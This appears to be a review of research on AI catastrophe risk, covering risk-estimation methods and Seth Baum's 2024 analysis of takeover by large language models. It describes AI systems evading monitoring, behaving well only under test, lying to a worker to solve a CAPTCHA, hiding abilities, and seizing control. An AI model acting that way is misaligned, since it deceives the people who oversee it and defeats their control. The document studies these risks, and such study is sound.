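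The size of the bias matters. If a machine with random desires would avoid being switched off 51% of the time, people would learn almost nothing from the thesis, but at 95% it would be nearly as alarming as Bostrom thought. Developers do not choose goals at random, so the figure for random desires is at best a starting point.

Even so, the framework remains in use. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey of technical research, presents both theses as key concepts. *The Veto Variable* bases its analysis of AI systems that people can override mainly on instrumental convergence.

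### Learning from past failures

Yampolskiy based his predictions on reported failures of AI systems rather than on theory. He extrapolated from the pattern he found and concluded that failures would become more frequent and more serious. He also distinguished AI safety from cybersecurity. A bank can survive a successful attack, and its security staff try to make such attacks rare. But if a single failure of a superintelligent system could be unrecoverable, its makers would have to prevent every failure.

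A list of reported AI failures is a poor basis for a trend because it grows for reasons unrelated to how well the systems work. In a hypothetical example, two of the 100 AI systems in use fail in one year, and ten years later 50 of 10,000 fail. The list is then growing 25 times faster, although the failure rate has dropped from 2% to 0.5%. Journalists also pay more attention to AI than they used to, and people have forgotten many of the early failures.

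Yampolskiy's prediction about the number of failures could still be right, since more systems in more important jobs can do more harm in total even if each one is more reliable. The seriousness of future failures is harder to extrapolate, because the systems on such a list of past failures could be switched off or repaired. A machine that resists being switched off would be a different kind of problem, and the case for expecting one still depends on the Omohundro–Bostrom theory.

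### Speed and the long term

Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, question whether a machine could take over quickly. They distinguish intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from *techne*, a more general ability to solve problems, for instance with the help of technology. People today are not much more intelligent than their distant ancestors but can do far more because they have better tools. Likewise, a highly intelligent machine might achieve little without suitable tools. Häggström and Rhodes acknowledge that, if this is right, the catastrophes in the papers by Torres, Miller and Häggström himself are less likely than people had suggested.

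The comparison with human history may exaggerate the delay, though, because people had to invent their tools one at a time, while a machine could start with existing ones, including the internet. In a paper in the same issue on the effects of ever faster computing, Sandberg warns that speed alone can cause "control gaps" and "overly fast or uncertain decisions". An AI system no cleverer than its operators could still act faster than they can check it.

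*Long-term trajectories of human civilization*, by Baum and 13 co-authors, covers a much longer period, of millions or billions of years. It considers futures in which civilisation stays much as it is, suffers a catastrophe, is transformed by technology or spreads beyond Earth, and combinations of these. AI could lead to any of the last three, or to all of them at once if a machine killed everyone and then settled other planets. The categories don't depend on whether an outcome is good, which makes them useful to readers who disagree about ethics but gives officials little guidance.

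The authors draw tentative conclusions about how near-future events could affect the distant future, and say that how people should respond depends on their ethical framework. Bostrom's expected-value argument similarly depends on counting future lives.

### Miller's two risks

Miller's paper starts from the puzzle that nobody has seen any sign of another civilisation, although the universe is old and enormous. The economist Robin Hanson proposed that there is a "great filter", a step that almost nothing gets past on the way from dead matter to a civilisation spread across the stars. If the filter is early, such as the origin of life, humanity is already through it, but if it is late, something probably destroys civilisations at about the stage humanity has reached.

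An unfriendly AI is a bad candidate for a late filter. It might destroy its makers, but it would then presumably spread through space to gather resources, and astronomers might see the results. A late filter has to stop civilisations before they build such an AI. Humanity could therefore die from the filter or from an unfriendly AI, but not from both, which is why Miller calls the two risks "anti-correlated".

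If two dangers cannot both strike, their probabilities add up, so a 10% chance of each means a 20% chance that one will strike, which is worse than facing one danger alone. Miller's paradox concerns what people should conclude when they have convincing evidence of both. The two warnings cannot both be right, so something may be wrong with the way people are producing warnings.

In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 civilisations are at humanity's stage. A late filter will destroy 100 of them, an unfriendly AI will destroy another 100, and 800 will survive. Half of each group have reliable experts, who warn of a danger only when it is real. The other half have experts with a 50% chance of warning of each danger, whether or not it is real.

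| Warnings received | Civilisations | Doomed | Share doomed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 525 | 25 | 5% |
| Late filter only | 175 | 75 | 43% |
| Unfriendly AI only | 175 | 75 | 43% |
| Both | 125 | 25 | 20% |

Only coin-tossing experts ever give both warnings, so a civilisation that hears both learns that its experts are useless and goes back to the original 20%. It is better off than a civilisation that hears one warning but worse off than one that hears none.

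The result depends on the same experts giving both warnings. If a separate source warned of each danger, and each source was 20 times as likely to warn when its danger was real as when it was not, one warning would put the chance of doom at about 72% and a second would raise it to about 83%. The evidence about AI comes mostly from arguments about goals and the behaviour of AI systems, and the evidence about a filter comes mostly from astronomy and biology. These look like separate sources, so Miller's argument is a weak reason for optimism, even if an unfriendly AI would be visible from far away.

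## The dispute over putting a probability on catastrophe

Miller had to invent the numbers in his table, because nobody knows how often civilisations at humanity's stage die out. Scholars of catastrophe have disagreed for years about how to find real numbers and when they need them. Much of this argument appeared in two of the five journals, beginning in *Risk Analysis* in 2013 and continuing in *Futures* in 2020.

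### Tonn and Stiefel's seven methods

Bruce Tonn, who later co-edited the 2015 issue of *Futures*, and Dorian Stiefel objected that researchers and commissions kept calling the risk of human extinction high without having estimated it by a rigorous method. *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks* (Tonn and Stiefel, 2013) compared seven ways to estimate it more rigorously.

The simplest of the four methods is to ask people to estimate the probability directly. A more careful assessor can split the risk into separate threats, then judge how likely each one is to occur and, if it did, to kill everyone. In evidential reasoning, the assessor judges only how strongly each piece of evidence supports or counts against survival. Humanity's record of adapting to new technology might count 25% towards survival and 5% against it, with the other 70% assigned to neither. Bayesian networks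 link causes and effects in a diagram and attach probabilities to the links.

Tonn and Stiefel called the other three methods innovative. Analysts could model influences found in scans for early signs of change, ask assessors for a probability after they have imagined specific ways humans could go extinct, or use large amounts of computing to model many possible worlds.

They judged the methods on nine criteria, including effort, transparency, credibility with officials and accuracy in other fields, and recommended combining several methods. The advice is sensible but hard to follow in a field where most people worked alone or in small institutes.

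### Ten methods and four criteria

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, collected 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard and sorted the available methods into ten groups. They rated each group for rigour (how well it uses scarce evidence), uncertainty (how well it measures and reports doubt), accessibility (whether a small team can use it) and utility (whether the results help and convince decision-makers).

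| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Historical data and toy models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large existing models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
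| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted opinions | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Enhanced questioning of experts | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The best-known analytical argument is the doomsday argument. If far more people were still to be born than have lived so far, anyone alive today would be unusually early in human history. That is unlikely, so the human future is probably not that long. Estimates based on versions of this argument range from a less than 2.5% chance of extinction within 5,100 years to a 20% chance within a century.

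Historical data can mislead almost as badly. Two groups of researchers used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory work on influenza, and their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million.

Beard and colleagues concluded that no method is best for every purpose. They rejected an idea they attribute to Tonn and Stiefel, that a panel of experts should see the results of every method before giving overall estimates. They feared that this would blend different perspectives into one and make the work too laborious for most researchers. Their ratings are informal judgements by a few people, roughly the kind of evidence they mark down in the table, though they explain their reasons.

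### Fault trees and expert elicitation

A fault tree starts from a failure and works backwards to its causes. The causes are joined by "or" gates, where any one cause is enough, and "and" gates, where all of them have to occur. Engineers developed the technique for safety work, and it suits AI systems that have several layers of protection.

Suppose a software company wants to know how likely its AI system is to steal customer data in a given year. The system might try because it has picked up a bad goal in training (2%) or because an outsider has tricked it with hidden instructions (3%). The theft succeeds only if monitoring misses the attempt (10%) and the automatic limits on the system's access also fail (20%). All these figures are invented. If the events are independent, the calculation is:

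- chance of an attempt: 1 − (0.98 × 0.97) = 4.9%
- chance of a successful theft: 4.9% × 10% × 20% = about 0.1%

The company can now see where to spend its money, because halving the chance that monitoring fails halves the total risk, while halving the chance of a trick by an outsider cuts it by only about 30%.

The weak point is the assumption that the safeguards fail independently. A system clever enough to evade monitoring can probably get round the access limits too. If those limits fail 80% of the time once monitoring has failed, the risk quadruples to about 0.4%. Bayesian networks handle such links much better, which is why Beard and colleagues rated them above fault trees for rigour and handling of uncertainty. But the analyst must then supply a probability for every link.

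Expert elicitation can supply those probabilities. Suppose the company runs a two-round Delphi study. In the first round, five engineers estimate the chance that monitoring misses the attempt at 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%. The engineer who said 60% explains that the system may recognise tests and behave well only during them. In the second round, the estimates are 5%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 50%. The median has doubled from 10% to 20%, which doubles the total risk in the tree. The company has also learned about a problem it may not have considered.

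Another version of elicitation, Roger Cooke's method, asks experts some questions with known answers and gives more weight to those who do well. There are no such questions about AI catastrophe. An analyst could instead test experts on predictions of short-term AI milestones, but Beard and colleagues saw no obvious way to tell how success at those relates to success at long-term prediction.

The questioner can also influence the result. In 2018 David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists how likely a natural disease was to kill a billion people, and many disputed that it could ever happen. He challenged them to give a fundamental reason why it was impossible and got them to think about what properties such a disease would need. Only one still ruled it out afterward. Beard and colleagues present this as successful elicitation. Manheim's questions probably did make the experts think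 harder, but his persistence in arguing may also have changed their minds.

### What the review made of AI estimates

Every source in Beard and colleagues' review that discussed the threat from AI relied, at least partly, on somebody's opinion without direct reference to a specific model, data or analytical argument. They also cite a fault tree for AI, from a 2017 paper by Baum, Anthony Barrett and Roman Yampolskiy, which probably fits this description because the tree sets out the logic but still needs somebody's opinion for the numbers. Judging by its title in Baum's list *Academic Publications*, the paper was about expert disagreement over superintelligence. A fault tree is useful for studying such disagreement because two people who disagree about the total probability can find the branch where their estimates differ.

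Most AI estimates came from surveys that simply took the median answer. Beard and colleagues thought many such surveys paid too little attention to who took part and to measuring uncertainty, and they praised the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues as the exception. Averaging works best when people judge independently, which is hard to ensure when they fill in a questionnaire at a conference, as the AGI-09 respondents did.

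Medians can also contradict each other. Suppose three experts estimate the chance of superintelligence this century, and the chance that it would kill everyone if it came:

| Expert | Superintelligence | Extinction if it comes | Extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| B | 50% | 2% | 1% |
| C | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Median | 50% | 10% | 2% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 5%, but the median expert's overall figure is 2%. A newspaper could report either number as the experts' estimate.

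Alexey Turchin, quoted in the review, argued that for safety purposes people should plan around the earliest time AGI might appear rather than the median date.

Beard and colleagues recommended replacing loose AI surveys with structured methods such as Delphi. One of their own notes contains a serious objection from Granger Morgan, an authority on expert elicitation, who warned against using elicitation for highly ambiguous phenomena on which there may be no reliable expertise. A careful procedure can stop experts from copying each other or hiding their reasons, but it cannot give them knowledge they do not have, and nobody has observed an AI takeover. Beard and colleagues reasonably reply that wide disagreement between experts is itself useful to know about in a field where claims often sound too confident.

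### Baum's reply and the answer to it

Baum replied in *Futures* later in 2020. He called the review excellent in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, his summary for the website of his institute, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. He agreed with most of the review and added three points.

Baum began with severity. An existential catastrophe is by definition an event that passes some minimum level of harm, which Beard and colleagues had set at the collapse of civilisation. So an analyst needs two probabilities, which Baum's reply calls P₁ and P₂, and multiplies them:

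P(existential catastrophe) = P₁ (the event happens) × P₂ (the harm reaches the threshold)

If there is a 10% chance of a nuclear war this century and a 5% chance that such a war would end civilisation, the risk of nuclear war ending civilisation this century is 0.5%. Estimating the first number requires studying how wars start, while estimating the second requires different experts, who study how well the survivors could cope. *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the reply, adds that the threshold is uncertain too, since nobody knows whether civilisation could recover after losing 99% of its people.

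For an AI takeover, P₁ would be the chance that AI systems gain control of the world and P₂ the chance that they use that control catastrophically. Whether anyone survives matters much less than it does after a nuclear war, because a hostile system in control could stop survivors from rebuilding.

*Existential Risk Assessment* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), a reply published in *Futures*, raised concerns about the term "existential catastrophe", which can be a neutral description or a value judgement. Bostrom had similarly accepted that extinction is a matter of fact but flawed realisation is not. An analyst who counts a future of contented people ruled by machines as a catastrophe will report a higher risk than one who does not.

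Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp make a sharper version of this complaint in *Democratising Risk*, which traces the field's founding ideas partly to the belief that a technologically mature future would contain enormous value, so failing to reach it would be a catastrophe. Someone who rejects that belief has little use for a probability of catastrophe that counts permanent stagnation.

Baum then added that, in the ratings, the methods that are harder to use do better on rigour, uncertainty and utility. The table mostly fits this pattern. Adapting a large model, for example, scores high on everything except accessibility, where it scores very low. Weighted opinions are the exception, since they are harder to collect than an ordinary survey and score no better on any criterion.

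Beard and colleagues accepted the trade-off but said that researchers could easily improve on both counts. This seems right, because the trade-off applies to methods used well, and many published estimates fall short of what their method allows. A few hours of training with free tools can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, and writing down one's assumptions takes hardly any time. The original review attributed these failures to concern for reputation, since an expert who admits doubt may look less credible and one who shows their reasoning may look wrong.

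The two sides differ most on whether a probability is needed. Beard and colleagues argued that people must quantify risks to choose between them, or to weigh a technology that lowers one risk while raising another. Baum replied that a probability matters only if it could change a decision, and that people should take any action that reduces a risk and has no downside, whatever the size of the risk. He added that many important decisions are made without any calculation, and that officials often learn more from the analysis than from the final figure.

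Almost every action has a downside, since money spent on one danger can't be spent on another. But Baum's point still holds in many cases if the analyst works out how large the risk must be to justify the action. Suppose outside inspections of AI companies cost $10 million and would cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by a tenth. The inspections are worth the money if the chance of disaster is above 1 in 100,000, so someone who puts it at 1% and someone who puts it at 20% can both support them. They would need to settle their difference if the proposal were to halt AI research for ten years, which would cost far more and might delay cures for diseases.

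In their reply, Beard and colleagues stressed that the appropriate kind of claim depends on its context. This is close to Baum's view, and they said they broadly agreed with him.

### When the argument itself is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg expressed their 2010 warning about mistakes in the analysis as a formula. They applied it to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, near Geneva. Some people feared that its collisions could destroy the Earth, but physicists had argued that the chance was negligible.

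Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

P(X|A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is the figure the experts calculate. P(X|not A) is the chance if it is not. Suppose the calculated risk is one in a billion, and one argument of this kind in a thousand contains a serious mistake. The total then depends almost entirely on what happens if there is a mistake:

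| P(X\|not A): risk if the argument is wrong | P(X): total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a thousand | 1 in a million |
| 1 in ten | 1 in 10,000 |

In the third row, for example, the first term contributes about 0.000000001 and the second contributes 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001. The total is about a thousand times the calculated risk, and it would barely change if refined physics put the calculated risk at one in a trillion.

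The formula doesn't show that the collider was dangerous, because a flawed proof of safety can still have a true conclusion and P(X|not A) might be tiny for other reasons. Sandberg's remedy, in the blog post *Thinking long-term, vast and slow*, is to find several independent arguments for safety. Two independent arguments that each have a one in a thousand chance of error will both fail only one time in a million. *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* later called CERN's reasoning "naive" and said it would meet much stronger resistance today.

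For AI, the formula matters most when someone claims that the risk is low. Suppose a company calculates a one in a million chance that its new system will cause a catastrophe. If there is a 1% chance that the analysis is flawed, and the risk in that case is one in a thousand, the total risk is about 11 in a million. Independent arguments are also harder to find than in physics. A company might argue that its system lacks dangerous abilities and also that it would not try to cause harm. If both arguments rest on tests that the system can recognise as tests, the same mistake would invalidate both.

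The formula also applies to pessimists' estimates. Someone who calculates a 20% risk of catastrophe, but thinks there is a 50% chance that the argument is wrong and a 2% risk if it is, should settle on 11%. The formula changes large estimates proportionally much less than tiny ones, but it can lower them as well as raise them.

### Estimates of AI risk in 2025 and 2026

Many of the best-known figures for AI catastrophe are still opinions. *Extinction of the human species*, a recent review, cites Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* that the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century is about one in six. Ord put the risk from AI alone at one in ten. According to the review, the overall figure comes from subjective judgements about individual risks, and Ord meant it only to show the order of magnitude.

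Survey medians can still be inconsistent. In the 2023 survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 5%. When the question specified people's inability to control AI as the cause, the median was 10%. The second figure should not be higher than the first, because loss of control is only one way AI could lead to that outcome.

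The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament came closer to what Beard and colleagues had recommended. Specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, gave estimates, discussed them in teams and revised them. The median AI specialist ended with a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster with 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to close the gap. The AI specialists know more about AI, while the superforecasters have the better forecasting record, though on questions that were soon resolved. Beard and colleagues had already warned that superforecasters do markedly worse beyond 12 months.

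A 2025 framework adapts probabilistic risk assessment to AI. Engineers use this method to trace chains of failure in nuclear plants and spacecraft and estimate their likelihood. Under the framework, assessors work through the ways an AI system could harm society, rate the likelihood and severity of each in broad bands, and record their evidence and assumptions. The results go into a report card with overall estimates. The framework's designers complain that current methods often rely on selective tests and undocumented assumptions. Beard and colleagues made much the same complaint about estimates of existential risk.

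Bands suit the evidence better than decimals because they imply less precision, but choosing a band for an unprecedented disaster is still a matter of opinion. Huw Price, one of CSER's founders, thinks this is no reason to refuse to estimate the risk. In *Big bang, low bar*, he points out that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to rely on either, and that decision-makers often have to work with contested expert judgements because doing nothing is also a choice. He adds that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny", so the puzzles about minuscule chances of enormous harm hardly apply.

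The exchange in *Futures* seems to have had little direct influence on any of this. *Extinction of the human species* cites Beard and colleagues on methods, and later work on natural catastrophes cites Baum's reply and Tonn and Stiefel as well. But the forecasting tournament grew out of Philip Tetlock's research on prediction, and the 2025 framework out of nuclear and aerospace engineering. The framework uses explicit pathways and documented assumptions, as the exchange had called for, but its designers could have learned both from the engineers. The most direct link between the exchange and current work on AI is Baum, who went on to analyse the risk of takeover by large language models in *Risk Analysis*.

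## Seth Baum's analysis of takeover by large language models in Risk Analysis

*Risk Analysis* published work on human extinction long before Baum's article on AI takeover appeared there in 2024. One of these earlier papers, mostly about natural disasters such as volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts, won an award from the society that runs the journal.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that the historical record makes some disasters look rarer than they are. People can study the Earth's past only because no disaster wiped out their ancestors, so they will find few traces of the types of disaster that usually kill everyone, however common those are.

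In their simplest model, P is the chance that a disaster happened in some past period and Q is the chance that humans would survive it. Given that people are alive to ask the question, the chance that the disaster happened is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, this comes to 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%. The true chance was 50%, so survivors who trust the record will underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues therefore rejected a well-known argument that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon for billions of years without destroying them.

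The Society for Risk Analysis' *Best Paper & Reviewer Awards* archive lists it as one of six best papers of 2010, alongside work on invasive species and mobile phones. The University of Oxford's *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life* calls it the winner of the award for best paper of the year, which suggests it was the only one.

Thomas (2024) disputes its main claim in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. He agrees that survivors see fewer disasters than the true rate would produce, but points out that long survival is itself evidence of a low rate, and concludes that the two effects cancel out. Suppose, as an invented example, that geologists find traces of two eruptions in 20 periods, and that each eruption had a 90% chance of killing everyone. They want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 10% or 50%. Survival with only two eruptions is about 1,600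 times more likely if the chance is 10%, which is also the frequency they observed. The deadliness of eruptions does not affect the comparison, because surviving two of them is equally unlikely in both cases.

Neither side's argument helps much with AI. Ćirković and colleagues mention AI only in a list of man-made dangers, and note that statistics from deep history are rarely informative about such dangers, so Baum, whom they thanked for discussions, needed a different method.

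### Two ways to lose control

Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, studied large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. LLMs learn patterns from huge amounts of text and produce text in reply to users. Baum thought they were arguably the first existing AI systems to make people worry about takeover. Earlier studies, including his own, were about hypothetical machines.

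Baum considered two reasons to ignore the subject. The first was that companies might be encouraging fear of takeover to make their products look powerful. He found this plausible but noted that corporations have usually played down the risks of their products. The second was that talk of takeover distracts from present harms, a version of the complaint Aicardi and colleagues had made in *Futures*. He replied that a careful finding of low risk would give people a better reason to concentrate on those harms.

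Baum defines an AI takeover catastrophe in two parts. First, one or more AI systems take control of the world, so that humans can no longer decide their own fate or shut the systems down. Second, the systems use that control in a way that causes a catastrophe. Baum concentrated on the first part because space was limited and because the second matters only if the first can happen.

Baum took two classes of scenario from earlier writers and adapted them to LLMs. In the rapid version, which Bostrom had emphasised in *Superintelligence*, a single system quickly becomes far more capable and overpowers everyone. His example is an LLM that tries to get better at choosing the next token, a short piece of text. It takes over and turns all the world's resources into a giant factory for choosing tokens, killing everyone in the process.

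The gradual version comes from the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch. In it, companies use LLMs to automate more and more of the economy, including the computers that run industry, infrastructure and the military. Profits rise at first, but eventually people can't remove the automation without great suffering. They lose oversight of it, and the systems deprive them of the resources they need to live. Baum stressed that both stories were illustrations, not predictions.

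### Seven characteristics and one equation

Baum avoided the terms AGI and superintelligence, because he wanted to know whether a system could take over, whatever its general level of intelligence. He instead used seven characteristics that earlier writers had linked to takeover:

- C1, intelligence amplification: the system can increase its own cognitive abilities, for example by rewriting its code or obtaining more computing power.
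- C2, strategizing: it can plan towards distant goals, even against intelligent opponents.
- C3, social manipulation: it can get people and institutions to help it, knowingly or not.
- C4, hacking: it can find and exploit security flaws to pursue its goals despite human opposition.
- C5, technology research: it can invent technologies that help it to thwart humans.
- C6, economic productivity: it can earn money or automate work in ways that improve its position relative to humans.
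- C7, dangerous goals: it pursues goals that would result in a takeover catastrophe if it achieved them.

He expressed the risk as

R = PT(C1…C6) × PK(C7)

PT is the probability that a system can take over, and PK is the probability that a takeover catastrophe follows if it can. Baum writes in one place that PT depends on C7, but he must mean that PK does. R has no separate term for the size of the harm because his definition already restricts the outcome to a catastrophe.

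If a new system had a 2% chance of being able to take over, and a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe if it could, the risk would be 0.5%. All figures in this example are invented. Halving either probability would halve the risk, so stronger limits on a system's abilities and better control of its goals would be equally useful.

PT is much harder to estimate than it appears from the equation. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of reaching the necessary level on each of the six capabilities. If it needs all six and they are independent, the chance that it has them all is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. If the capabilities tend to arrive together as systems improve, the chance could be close to 50%. If a system can manage without some of them, it could be higher still. Baum says the capabilities help each other, since a system that can manipulate people can use that skill to hack, and can spend its profits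 on research.

PT and PK are also linked. Baum thought a system that only reproduces patterns in text might lack the notion of taking over, but then it probably could not take over either. A system that understood the world might have both the ability and the dangerous goals. The table gives each theory an even chance of being true:

| Theory | PT | PK | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system only reproduces patterns | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% |
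| The system understands the world | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Average | about 10% | 45% | about 8% |

Multiplying the average PT by the average PK gives 4.5%, a little over half the correct figure. PK has to be the probability for systems able to take over, and almost all of those are of the second kind, so the correct PK is about 80%.

C1 to C6 may fit gradual takeover badly because they come from Bostrom's account of rapid takeover, in which a system has to defeat people who resist it. Baum found it hard to imagine any takeover without significant strategizing. But in his own gradual scenario, people hand over control voluntarily because automation is profitable, so a system might gain control without being able to outwit anyone. His method might therefore produce a low risk estimate while that scenario was already under way.

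### Why Baum gave no number

Baum called his model "lightly structured" and did not assign probabilities. Few people had studied what a takeover requires, so he did not know whether his seven characteristics were necessary or sufficient, or how to combine them. Information about LLMs was also incomplete because developers did not always disclose how they had built their systems, nobody fully understood what happened inside them, and much of the research had not been peer reviewed.

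He was also wary of using expert elicitation to get the missing numbers. Like Granger Morgan, he thought some subjects have no experts, and that the probability of LLMs causing a takeover catastrophe might be one of them.

Later figures support his caution. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, while Elon Musk puts it at about 20%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind LLMs, gives 10% to 20% but says that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Estimates from AI models vary far less. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports an average of 10.2%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement is weak evidence about the real risk, since the models probably learned from many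 of the same texts.

Relative estimates may be more useful than absolute ones. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts' forecasts imply that the risk of a deadly global catastrophe related to AI is five times higher if progress is rapid than if it is slow. A government could learn from this that the speed of progress affects the risk, even if it does not trust the absolute figures.

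Baum's analysis would be more useful with a numerical probability, because the number could change a decision, which was his own test in *Futures*. He judged the probability that LLMs of the time could take over to be low, "perhaps very low". That could mean one in a thousand or one in a billion, and a costly safety measure might make sense only at one in a thousand.

Baum deliberately left out some technical detail. A precise account of what makes an AI system able to take over the world would help regulators recognise one, but it could also help someone reckless build one. He described the characteristics briefly, relying mainly on summaries of earlier work, and argued that a complete list should not go into much detail even if someone could write one. This precaution is reasonable, but it means readers can't check how much hacking or strategizing ability he thought a takeover would need.

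### What the models of the time could do

Baum found that the LLMs of the time showed some sign of all six capabilities but fell far short of what a takeover might require.

On intelligence amplification, Baum noted that researchers had used an LLM to answer maths and science questions and then improved it by training it on its own answers. Another team had done something similar with a million programming puzzles. But the gains were confined to particular subjects, and the best new models still came from companies' massive spending on computing power, hardware and software. Baum said he would be much more concerned if existing LLMs were doing most of the leading research on LLMs.

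Baum judged strategizing to be the most important capability for takeover and one of the weakest in LLMs. When researchers asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, for a sentence that still made sense backwards, it gave "We need both to survive", which becomes "Survive to both need we". LLMs had produced text about avoiding shutdown or gaining resources, but Baum thought they might only be copying patterns from their training data.

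LLMs did better at social manipulation. In one incident, an LLM got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by claiming to be a person with impaired vision. LLMs had also succeeded in a game in which one player secretly kills the others, and the more advanced models were better at it. They still made things up and sometimes missed the point. For example, when asked how to manage the creation of a new universe, ChatGPT gave advice suitable for a small business.

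In both hacking and technology research, LLMs were tools for humans. They could help people find security flaws or repair hardware bugs, but Baum saw a gap between giving such help and carrying out an operation alone. Scientists had used them in chemistry and biochemistry, with mixed results. Meta withdrew its scientific model Galactica after three days because it kept inventing false science.

Some studies had found that LLMs raised productivity most among lower-skilled workers. Baum thought LLMs might earn some income that could contribute to a takeover, but doubted that they could automate the whole economy. He also noted that LLM companies were losing a lot of money.

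Baum reached no firm answer on whether LLMs have dangerous goals. If an LLM's goal is to choose the best token, taking over the world might help it do so, and that goal does not require humans. This description is simplified, since developers also train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. But Baum's doubt about whether an LLM has goals in any strong sense does not depend on this description.

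The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* describes LLMs as especially weak at intelligence amplification, strategizing, hacking and technology research. Baum still did not put the probability of takeover at zero, because LLMs might have abilities that nobody had noticed, takeover might require less than he supposed, and an LLM might hide its abilities to look safe. He thought unnoticed abilities were unlikely because LLMs had received so much attention, but admitted that deliberate concealment would be hard to rule out for any AI system.

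### Future models and warning signs

Baum was less sure about later systems. He thought shortages of training text, money and computing power might slow progress, and cited a projection that high-quality text would run out by 2026. Better algorithms or text written by LLMs might offset these shortages. Researchers also disagreed about whether deep learning, the method LLMs use to find patterns in data, could produce every kind of intelligence. Baum himself thought LLMs posed a low risk because deep learning seemed fundamentally limited, but he warned readers not to rely heavily on any one person's opinion, including his.

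Baum drew the risk from ever larger LLMs as a curve that rises and then flattens when extra size no longer adds ability, sketching it by hand to emphasise that nobody knew its shape. He also considered systems that combine an LLM with other kinds of AI. In 2022 Meta built such a system to play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal, and used planning software to make up for the LLM's weak strategizing. Baum thought combinations like this might be the most likely way for LLMs to contribute to a takeover.

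Baum therefore advised governments that policy on the LLMs of the time could concentrate on problems other than takeover. For future systems, he favoured measures that work reasonably well whatever happens, such as strong regulators and better risk management inside AI companies, which would help with many problems at once.

Baum opposed extreme measures for the time being. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had proposed a worldwide ban on training more powerful LLMs, enforced by air strikes on data centres if necessary. Some of the countries building advanced AI also have nuclear weapons, so enforcing the ban could start a nuclear war. Baum thought the trade-off between the risks of AI takeover and nuclear war was hard to resolve in general, but the danger of war did not seem justified when LLMs were so far from being able to take over.

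In the meantime, he wanted people to monitor for warning signs, including increases in the capabilities on his list. Signs of significant change could justify stronger measures, such as "halting further R&D until the danger is resolved". Governments would have to act before a takeover, because they might be powerless afterwards. But he wrote in the abstract that "unless and until such signs emerge, more aggressive governance measures may be unwarranted".

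### The journal after Baum's article

The article went online in June 2024, and the journal included it in the first of two special-issue volumes on AI. In *Artificial Intelligence for Risk Analysis and the Risks of AI*, Bier, Borgonovo and colleagues (2025) announced that volume for April 2025. Baum's paper was the only one of the 14 they introduced that was about takeover. They described its subject as a "potential takeover of key decisions" by AI, which sounds milder than his definition, and did not mention his recommendation.

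The same editors introduced the second volume of the special issue in March 2026. The AI papers in Risk Analysis that month included studies of medical AI, the use of an LLM to analyse failure reports from nuclear plants, and the security of AI in carbon trading. Nobody seems to have published a full reply to Baum in the journal, although his claim about deep learning would have been easy to dispute.

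Outside the journal, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes to track the danger with "indications and warning", the method intelligence agencies use to spot an approaching threat. This is close to Baum's advice on monitoring, though the institute could easily have got the idea from the agencies.

### The same seven characteristics in 2026

Baum's evidence mostly dates from 2022 and 2023. Evidence from 2026 is much stronger on some characteristics, but a good deal of it comes from AI companies, which still have an interest in making their products look powerful.

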